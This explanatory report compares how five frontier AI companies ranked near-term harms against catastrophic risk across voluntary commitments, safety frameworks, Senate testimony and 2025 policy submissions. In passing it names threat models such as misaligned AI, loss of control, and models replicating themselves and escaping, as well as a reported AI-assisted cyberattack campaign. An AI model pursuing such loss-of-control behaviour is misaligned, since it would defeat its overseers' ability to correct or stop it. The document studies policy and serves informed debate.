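# How frontier AI companies' public policy positions rank near-term harms against catastrophic risk

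## Which risks did the 2023 and 2024 safety commitments put first?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta are American companies that build or sell large general-purpose AI models and lobby governments about how to regulate them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google develops its Gemini models through Google DeepMind, its London-based laboratory. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells products that run on OpenAI's models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for releasing models that anyone could download. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day.

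Since 2023 all five companies have told governments what could go wrong with such models, in voluntary commitments, testimony, written submissions and essays by their leaders. Their choice of emphasis has affected legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the companies' own safety policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

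Near-term harms are those that AI already causes or soon could at ordinary scale, such as bias, loss of privacy, fraud, disinformation, harm to children and job loss. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage to a whole society. This could happen through misuse, such as using a model to help build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or through loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Existential risk, the possible end of humanity, is the extreme case.

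Cyberattack and job loss can each be a near-term harm or a catastrophic risk, depending on their scale. Criminals already use AI to write fraudulent emails, but an attack on a power grid could kill many people, and models have been getting closer to enabling attacks that severe. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A call centre that replaces its staff with AI does ordinary harm, while a change fast enough to put most people out of work would destabilise a whole society. Company texts mostly discuss cyberattack in its severe form and job loss, when they mention it at all, in its ordinary form.

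### Three ways to infer a ranking

Companies seldom publish a ranking of these risks. The closest thing to one is a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed, but its chief executive did not, nor did anyone from Meta's leadership.

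The sentence places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but leaves open whether it should come before bias or job loss. A signatory could consistently treat both extinction and these nearer-term harms as top priorities. The signatories spoke for themselves and not for their companies, but three chief executives still endorsed the claim that their own product carries a risk of extinction.

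For everything else a reader has to infer the order, and there are three reasonable tests:

- **Order:** which risk comes first in the text.
- **Space:** how much of the text each risk gets.
- **Strength:** for which risk the company promises, or asks governments to impose, the most demanding measure.

The order in which a commitment lists risks is weak evidence of priority, since a drafter may list things out of habit. The space given to each risk is slightly better evidence, but it also depends on how simple the danger is and how technical the remedy is. The strength of the promise about each risk deserves the most weight, because a promise to hold back a product could cost a company a great deal of money.

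### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. All five of the companies above were among them, with Amazon and the start-up Inflection. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out eight promises:

1. Red-team models, which means attacking them on purpose to find faults, with testers from inside and outside the company.
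2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Build watermarks or other signs of provenance, so that users can tell when sound or pictures come from AI.
6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do, including their effects on fairness and bias.
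7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Use frontier AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Judged by the order in which they list risks, the commitments put catastrophic risk slightly ahead. The red-teaming promise lists five subjects that deserve "significant attention", in this order: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of giving models tools, including control of physical systems; models' capacity to copy themselves; and bias and discrimination. But the opening line of the same promise puts "societal risks" before national security concerns, so the order is weak evidence of priority.

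The catastrophic risks among the five subjects on the White House list seem to have come from tests that at least one laboratory had already run, with bias added at the end. In an account written for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, OpenAI said that outside testers had examined CBRN weapons, cyber risk, tool use and self-replication before GPT-4's release that March. The first four subjects on the White House list are the same, in the same order, except that the White House left out nuclear weapons. This match doesn't establish who drafted the list. OpenAI was also describing only "frontier risks", so its testers may have examined bias as well.

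The commitments devote more text to near-term harms than to catastrophic risk. The provenance promise deals with deception and the research promise with bias, privacy and the protection of children, while no promise deals with catastrophic risk alone. Bias also appears in the promises on red-teaming and reporting. The text on watermarks is the longest after red-teaming, and is detailed enough to specify that the default voice of an AI assistant does not need a mark. On job loss, the companies agreed only to support education and training so that students and workers could "prosper from the benefits of AI".

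The strength of the promises doesn't clearly show which risks came first, because all of them are fairly mild. No company promised to withhold a model based on what testers found. The most concrete promises are about securing model weights. The companies agreed to limit access to staff who need it and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats, which protects trade secrets as well as the public. On bias, they agreed to do research and publish the results. The provenance promise requires more, since companies have to build tools and put them in their products.

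Under the agreement's scope clause, promises that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Much of the agreement therefore covered only future models, not those producing biased or misleading output in July 2023, even where it addressed bias.

The text is also limited as evidence because all seven companies accepted the same wording, in an agreement that the White House announced, so it cannot be used to distinguish Meta's priorities from Anthropic's. It does show that all seven were willing to accept commitments that covered both bias and bioweapons.

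The White House also gave no method for holding the companies to account, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). EPIC wanted enforceable rules on fairness, privacy and civil rights, which belong to the near-term half of the package.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring rubric. They applied it to the sixteen companies that had signed by then, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies scored lowest on the promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

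That last figure could reflect either secrecy or neglect, because the rubric was based on public disclosure and companies have good reason not to reveal how they guard their weights. Either way, outsiders had very little evidence about whether companies had fulfilled the promise that bears most directly on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months after the White House announcement, the balance had changed. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, again including all five, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others joined later, and the UK government (2024) added more organisations to its official list in February 2025.

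The central duty was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy naming dangerous levels of capability and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The companies agreed to proceed roughly as follows:

- Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
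- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
- Explain how safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
- Go on developing or deploying the model only if the risk that remains stays below them.

The 2024 commitments include a stronger promise than any in the 2023 text. The companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

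The text does not define or list "severe risks". Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and has to explain how it chose them. So a company could in principle have set a threshold for severe discrimination or for harm to children.

The 2024 Seoul agreement still addressed near-term harms. In an opening paragraph, the companies reaffirmed most of their 2023 promises, including provenance signals and research on societal risks, but in narrower terms. The red-teaming promise, which had named bias and discrimination, now refers to "severe and novel threats". The agreement doesn't mention bias, privacy or children, all of which appear in the 2023 White House text. Its eight numbered commitments all concern managing severe risk, either directly or through general duties of accountability and openness.

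The Seoul commitments put catastrophic risk first, giving it the most space and the strongest promises. The order of the text is weak evidence of priority, because the older promises appear near the top but plainly serve as background. Part of the change reflects the occasion, since the summit continued a series that the UK had begun in 2023 with frontier AI safety as its theme. Signing a text about severe risk does not mean that a company now gives bias a lower priority. What the companies wrote when they had to supply the details themselves is better evidence.

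### What the safety frameworks cover

Three of the five companies published their frameworks before the Seoul announcement: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind four days beforehand. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the three in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found four recurring dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, autonomous replication, and the automation of AI research. Microsoft and Meta published their frameworks in February 2025. METR's later index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twenty companies. Twelve had published a framework, six had not, and IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

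The frameworks have changed a good deal since. The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, begins with chemical and biological weapons. One threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known type of weapon. A higher one covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The policy then covers misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

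Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, "harmful manipulation", automated AI research and misalignment. Google DeepMind's first version did not include manipulation as a domain.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company says it handles the gravest risks, and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise this framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

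| Company | Framework | Misuse | Autonomy and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack | AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons; harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned AI; automated research |
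| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation | Misalignment; automated AI research |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack | Advanced autonomy |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack | None |

The companies share a concern about chemical and biological weapons but are more divided over loss of control. Meta's February 2025 framework is unusual in omitting loss of control, which is consistent with the fact that Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement.

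None of the six frameworks sets a threshold for bias, loss of privacy, everyday fraud, harm to children or job loss. The companies deal with some of these elsewhere. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google refers to its wider responsibility practices. The omission is not evidence of indifference, since a company may well spend more on filtering abusive content than on testing for bioweapons. But a harm covered only by a usage policy, which mostly restrains customers, falls outside the document that is supposed to restrain the company.

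Disinformation is the exception, because its place in OpenAI's frameworks has changed twice. The company's first framework, of December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, of April 2025, removed persuasion from the list and left it to be handled through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Thirteen months later, OpenAI included it again in the framework it wrote to satisfy regulators, under the name of harmful manipulation and with election interference as an example. The law seems to have led the company to restore a risk it had chosen to drop. OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and still thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it.

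Companies' severity thresholds also exclude most near-term harms. The severe harms in OpenAI's legal framework include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic sets a far higher threshold, at existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Biased hiring software or gradual job loss could harm a great many people without meeting either threshold, because the harm is spread thinly and not tied to a single incident.

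Companies would have to carry out the Seoul promise not to build through their frameworks, and several have since qualified that promise. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower, and deployment only of those at "medium" or lower. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It rewrote that commitment in February 2026, a year after the companies' submissions to Washington had turned to competition with China. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

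Google makes a similar point about safeguards that work only if everyone adopts them. When it judges whether a misuse risk is acceptable, it considers what other publicly available models can already do, and it does not require deployment safeguards before further development. This is much looser than the Seoul wording, although the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why.

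Even in this weaker form, the conditions on release apply to weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. None of the five companies' frameworks sets a level of bias or job loss at which the company would withhold a model.

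## Which risks did the companies stress before Congress?

Each witness before Congress writes a separate statement, so testimony shows one company's emphasis more clearly than the joint pledges do. But the committee chooses the subject and its members choose the questions, so a company's priorities are clearest where its witness raised a risk nobody had asked about or passed over one that was relevant to the hearing.

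### Altman in May 2023

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), has separate headings for privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic impacts. Most of the text under them is about products already on sale. Altman wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to produce factual content, and that users could keep their conversations out of training. The cybersecurity section is mainly about protecting OpenAI's own models and data. On jobs, Altman expected some displacement. He said OpenAI was funding research into remedies such as modernised unemployment insurance but did not want to shape those policies directly.

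Altman's statement covers catastrophic risk in a few sentences. He mentioned the outside tests of GPT-4 for weapons information and autonomous action, and said OpenAI was also developing tests for capabilities that might destabilise public safety or national security. The statement does not mention extinction, although Altman signed the one-sentence warning about it two weeks later.

Altman does not request a new law under any of the six headings. His main request, near the end, is that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would have to test such models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Experts from many organisations would keep the standards up to date, and governments would consider some form of international oversight.

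Near-term harms received the most space, but the strongest request concerned the most capable models. The difference in space arose partly because OpenAI could report refusal rates and privacy settings, and had much less to report about dangers that no model yet posed.

The written statement doesn't specify which capabilities should trigger a licence. Altman gave examples only under questioning (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed independent audits, an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could replicate itself and escape "into the wild". Senator Jon Ossoff then asked which capabilities should make a model subject to licensing. Altman would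 have preferred to answer later in writing, but named two: the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

These were quick answers to leading questions, and Kennedy had assumed a catastrophe in his question. Still, Altman was free to choose the examples, and only persuasion is closely related to the six headings. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from its main safety framework.

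Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could design a licence broad enough to cover harmful content. Altman replied that the licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI's strongest proposal to Congress would therefore not have covered the models causing the harms that take up most of its written statement.

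Altman favoured lighter rules for those harms. He said people should know when an image is AI-generated and should be able to keep their data out of training. Asked whether the country needed a national privacy law, he said it would "be good" but, when pressed on what it should contain, called the subject far outside his expertise.

Altman was also reluctant to describe the worst case. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman replied with optimism about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and industry critic who was also at the hearing, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that he still hadn't told the senators what was.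 Altman then said, without giving examples, that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many different ways.

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked whether transparency, accountability and limits on use were good principles to start from. Altman agreed and added, unprompted, that it was appropriate for the hearing to have spent most of its time on current risks, but that Congress should also discuss how to confront more capable systems. This is about as close as he came that day to ranking present harms against future ones.

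China also came up, but only as a caveat. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, the first danger Altman named was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, again on how to regulate AI, and gave a much plainer ranking. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted risks by when they would arrive:

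- **Short term:** bias, privacy, copyright, factual errors and misinformation, all present already or about to be.
- **Medium term, two to three years away:** misuse of AI for large-scale destruction, above all through biology.
- **Long term:** loss of control over autonomous systems, with existential risk at the extreme.

Employment did not fit into a single group of risks, because AI's effect on it would change over time. Amodei asked the senators to focus on the medium term. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported him saying at the hearing that this period posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

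The claim rested on six months of work with biosecurity specialists. They asked whether AI models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that people can't find on Google or in textbooks and that normally take specialised expertise. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from the pace of progress and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. His testimony describes the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail", and he offered to say more in private briefings. That precaution is sensible for this subject, but it left the public unable to check the evidence behind the ranking.

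Amodei ranked loss of control lower as a policy matter because he thought long-term risks were too abstract to legislate against directly, not because he thought it less serious. He suggested that Congress might do better to address nearer dangers, as practice for the long-term ones.

Amodei's requests match the ranking. Amodei asked that new models have to pass safety tests during development and before release, with national security risks as the "top priority". He accepted that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary, three years before the industry's 2026 calls for a slowdown. Yet his first recommendation was to secure the supply chain for chips and models so that the United States kept its lead. He presented strict standards and a US lead as complementary, since a secure lead would give the country room to impose strict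 rules on its own companies.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, appeared before the subcommittee on 12 September 2023. By then Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had drafted a framework that included a licensing regime, so Smith was endorsing an existing proposal. *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023) set out three goals for Congress: first, safety and security; second, existing protections for consumers and citizens, including privacy, civil rights, children's needs and safeguards against deepfakes and election interference; and third, better government services through AI.

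The remedies differ sharply in strength. Smith supported licences for developers of the most capable models and for the data centres running them. The developers might also have to notify the government before large training runs. AI that controlled power grids, traffic or emergency services would need "safety brakes". Regulators would define which systems were high-risk, developers would build in a way to shut them down, and operators would regularly test that people could still do so. Smith admitted that few such systems existed yet but did not think this excused delay. Quartz (2023) reported that, at the hearing, Smith called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk scenarios.

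On bias, by contrast, Smith thought existing law was enough. A bank may not discriminate between mortgage applicants by race or gender, whether or not it uses AI to assess them. Regulators and courts would only have to learn how to apply the rules to AI. He was more willing to accept new law on deception, including a possible duty to label AI-generated images and video where the risk of harm was significant.

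Smith's idea of catastrophe was also narrower than Amodei's. In his written testimony, he focused on infrastructure failures and on criminals or hostile states obtaining powerful models, and did not mention biological weapons or extinction. A large cloud company knows these risks well, and licensed data centres would probably have cost Microsoft less than they would have cost smaller rivals.

A week later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's implications for national security. Of the four hearings, this one was the most natural place to discuss weapons. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, named "two defining issues", safety and access, and offered the open release of AI models as a way to address both. The written testimony gives phishing scams and misinformation as examples of misuse and doesn't mention biological or chemical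 weapons.

According to the official record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024), LeCun told senators that human-level intelligence was "still out of reach" and that earlier openly released language models had not led to the harms people feared. He argued that openness made a model safer because many outsiders could find and report its faults. He did stress the danger of concentrated control, saying that if AI systems came to hold all human knowledge, it would be "too dangerous" for them to be proprietary. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist on the same panel, agreed that openness helped technology to spread but was less convinced that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific powerful models.

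LeCun and Amodei both warned against relinquishing AI to America's adversaries. To prevent this, Amodei wanted to guard model weights against theft and "uncontrolled release", while LeCun wanted to release models so that American developers could build on them faster than anyone else. LeCun told the committee that his job did not involve developing products or policies, so his testimony is weaker evidence of Meta's policy than Altman's is of OpenAI's.

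| Witness | Subject of the hearing | Risks with the most space | Strongest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Rules for AI | Privacy, children, accuracy, disinformation, jobs | Licensing or registration above a capability threshold |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Principles for regulation | Biological misuse within two to three years | Compulsory tests that models must pass before release |
| Smith, Microsoft | Legislation on AI | Failure or misuse of highly capable systems | Licences for frontier models and their data centres |
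| LeCun, Meta | National security | Scams and misinformation, briefly | Common standards for transparency and testing |

The first three witnesses testified before the same subcommittee on much the same subject, so the differences in their testimony probably reflect the companies more than the questions. Despite these differences, all three wanted their strictest rule to apply to the most capable models. Of the three, only Meta did not ask for a requirement that models would have to meet before release.

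No one from Google or Google DeepMind testified at these four hearings. The closest comparable testimony came from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2024 alongside Smith and Meta's Nick Clegg. That hearing was about foreign interference in the coming election, and all three talked about deepfakes and influence campaigns, so it is weak evidence of how Google ranked risks. Smith had put the licensing of frontier models ahead of election interference a year earlier, which shows how much a committee can set the agenda.

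### Did distant fears crowd out present harms?

Some critics thought Congress was hearing about the wrong risks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said in 2023 that fear of super-powerful AI was unfounded and distracted people from problems they already faced. Christina Montgomery of IBM made a related point while testifying beside Altman that May. Asked about the perils of a new agency, she warned against "not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today", according to Hendrix. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, rather than the underlying technology.

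Altman's answer to Hirono partly supports the objection. If Congress had focused on licensing future models, the law would not have covered a chatbot that invented an accusation in 2023.

Amodei's testimony contains the best argument that Congress need not choose between catastrophic risk and near-term harms. If the government builds the skills and institutions to test whether models help with biological weapons, which is the graver risk, it can also use them to test for lesser ones, including bias, misinformation, and threats to privacy and child safety.

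This reply works better for some harms than for others. A test before release can show that a model repeats slurs or gives dangerous advice to children, but not how a particular bank will use the model to sort loan applications, which is why both Montgomery and Smith wanted rules at the point of use. Amodei also wrote only that the tests "could" cover such concerns, while national security had top priority, so an agency short of staff would reach bias last.

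The objection does not accurately describe what senators cared about. Near the end of Altman's hearing, Hawley listed the harms discussed: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to free elections. None was catastrophic in the sense of causing mass death. The distant fears did not prevail in legislation either. By the summer of 2025 Congress had passed no licensing law for frontier models, but it had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress had also failed to pass a general law on privacy or algorithmic bias, but that failure began long before anyone testified about extinction.

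### The same companies in 2025

Altman and Smith testified again on 8 May 2025, this time at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Two years earlier, Altman had told senators that OpenAI would be enthusiastic about a licensing agency. He now said, when asked, that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light federal framework, along with the power stations and data centres that larger models would need.

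The hearing's title explains some of this, because senators who call a hearing on winning a race will ask witnesses about speed. It doesn't explain why Altman reversed his position on licensing, since he could have defended a licence limited to the most capable models, as he had in 2023. Concern about China, a caveat in 2023, was now the main argument, and the companies had already made it to the White House in March.

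Smith's emphasis changed more than his views. In 2023 he told senators that printing began in Germany but that the Dutch and the English gained most by embracing it. He used this point about adoption to argue for accountability, because people adopt technology they trust. In 2025 he argued that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the AI race. This time he used the point to argue for building and exporting, and asked for faster permits, more skilled workers and more research funding. He put less emphasis on licences for frontier models.

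Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified on 25 June 2025 to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's focus gave him even more reason to discuss China, and he called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. But he also told members that the country had to get safety right as well as win the AI race, and he asked for federal testing of models for national security risks. His recommendations roughly matched Amodei's from 2023, in the same order. Anthropic had put the supply chain ahead of testing from the start, which made it easier for the company to talk about China without dropping catastrophic risk.

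In December 2025, two House Homeland Security subcommittees heard from Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, and Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Witnesses had warned about China all year, and members were now asking about an attack that had already been carried out with a commercial product.

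## What did the companies ask for in the 2025 AI Action Plan?

On 23 January 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. He had already revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had placed some light requirements on developers. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the public to comment by 15 March.

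Officials asked for ideas that would strengthen the country's position and "prevent unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hindering private sector innovation", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Five days later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The government received 10,068 comments, including one from each of the five companies, and published them in April.

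Companies answering a written request choose which topics to put first, whereas senators at a hearing can turn the discussion to bioweapons or children. The replies are therefore good evidence of what each company wanted from this administration, but weaker evidence of what it feared, because the administration had asked how the United States could win the AI race.

### OpenAI's five proposals

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, submitted fifteen pages on 13 March, with a line from Trump's order at the top. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. His evidence was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. Lehane thought R1's reasoning was at best level with that of several American models, but he took it as a sign that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He made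 five proposals:

1. Preempt state laws, as part of a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government.
2. Keep export controls on China while making it easier to sell American AI to most other countries.
3. Protect the right to train models on copyrighted work.
4. Build power lines, data centres and a trained workforce, with government help in raising the money.
5. Get federal agencies to adopt AI faster, partly by shortening security approvals that took 12 to 18 months.

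The first proposal deals with catastrophic risk. Lehane complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. Companies that joined the partnership would get liability protection, including exemption from state rules on "frontier model security". His example of such rules was California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024 and would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass-casualty harms. Although the 781 bills covered AI of every kind, the exemption was aimed at laws on catastrophic risk.

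In return, companies could work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Lehane listed six tasks for the government. One was to give companies tools and classified intelligence to reduce the national security risks that frontier models make worse. Cyber and CBRN risk appear only in this task, as examples in brackets, and it also covers economic espionage by China. OpenAI did not ask for any test that a model would have to pass, although Altman had proposed licences for the most capable models two years earlier.

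The export proposal reads partly like a sales plan. Lehane compared the "total addressable market" (the whole world except China and its few allies) with the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic" AI. He wanted more countries in the top tier of the existing export rule, with no cap on their computing power. On copyright, he warned that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer found it absurd to suggest that paying for licences would immediately lose the race.

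OpenAI's submission mentions near-term harms, but mostly as faults of a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek compromised its users' privacy and that its models more readily explained how to commit identity fraud.

### What the other four companies wanted

Anthropic (2025) filed a week earlier and put model testing first. It asked the federal government to develop the capacity to assess any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for "national security uses and misuses", and to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models. As evidence, it cited "concerning improvements" in the ability of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, to support parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, although Anthropic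 didn't think R1 was capable enough to be a direct security threat.

Second, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls. It wanted to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which were allowed at the time, and to reduce the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy without review. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It based all these requests on a forecast that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

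Google began its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) with electricity. It argued that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It wanted Congress to preempt state laws on frontier models, and it wanted "balanced" export controls that would burden American cloud providers less. Most of its discussion of catastrophic risk is in the last part, on international policy. There Google supported voluntary federal evaluations for CBRN and cyber risk, and proposed that other countries accept tests done with a developer's home government, so that a company could "test once, run everywhere".

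Google also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers. Platformer pointed out that such misuse would include someone using a future Gemini model to create a new pathogen.

Microsoft asked for a stronger electricity grid, access to publicly funded data, laws against deepfake fraud and a national effort to teach AI skills, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. It also wanted proper funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that develops federal guidance on AI risk. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes Microsoft as arguing that people will adopt AI only if they trust both the technology and the organisations using it. Brad Smith made much the same argument to the Senate in 2023.

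Meta spent most of its submission defending open models. It told the White House that they were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and that export controls on them would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention that researchers had already used its own open model, Llama, to build applications for the Chinese military.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
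|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Preemption through a voluntary partnership | Federal testing of powerful models | Energy for data centres | Computing power and energy | Support for open models |
| Model testing | Voluntary | Federal capacity now; compulsory if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary, and accepted abroad | Funding for NIST's work on measurement | – |
| CBRN and cyber | Classified intelligence for companies | Main reason for testing | Federal evaluations | Stronger cyber defence | – |
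| Loss of control | None | A study of control over "highly agentic models" | None | – | – |
| Bias | None | None | None | – | – |
| Jobs | Training; new jobs in construction | Monitoring of economic effects | Training and retraining | National skills effort | – |
| State laws | Preempt those on frontier model security | No position | Preempt those on frontier models | – | Preempt |
| Export controls | Strict for China, looser for most others | Tighter | Lighter for cloud providers | – | None on open models |

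A dash means that Carvão and colleagues, Platformer and PYMNTS describe no position, though the company may have taken one. For Microsoft and Meta, the first request is the one that PYMNTS's summary lists first.

### Did catastrophic risk disappear or change its name?

Platformer wrote that Anthropic had put its warnings about AI in "the language of national security", and compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. Platformer also counted how often the companies used the word "safety", and found that OpenAI and Google each used it once and Meta never did. Lehane's fifteen-page submission for OpenAI actually used the word three times, which is still rare.

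For weapons and cyberattacks, mainly the name changed. Anthropic gave newer evidence for the same biological danger that Amodei had described to the Senate in 2023. He had already called national security the "top priority" for testing. OpenAI and Google also kept CBRN and cyber risk, but gave them far less space.

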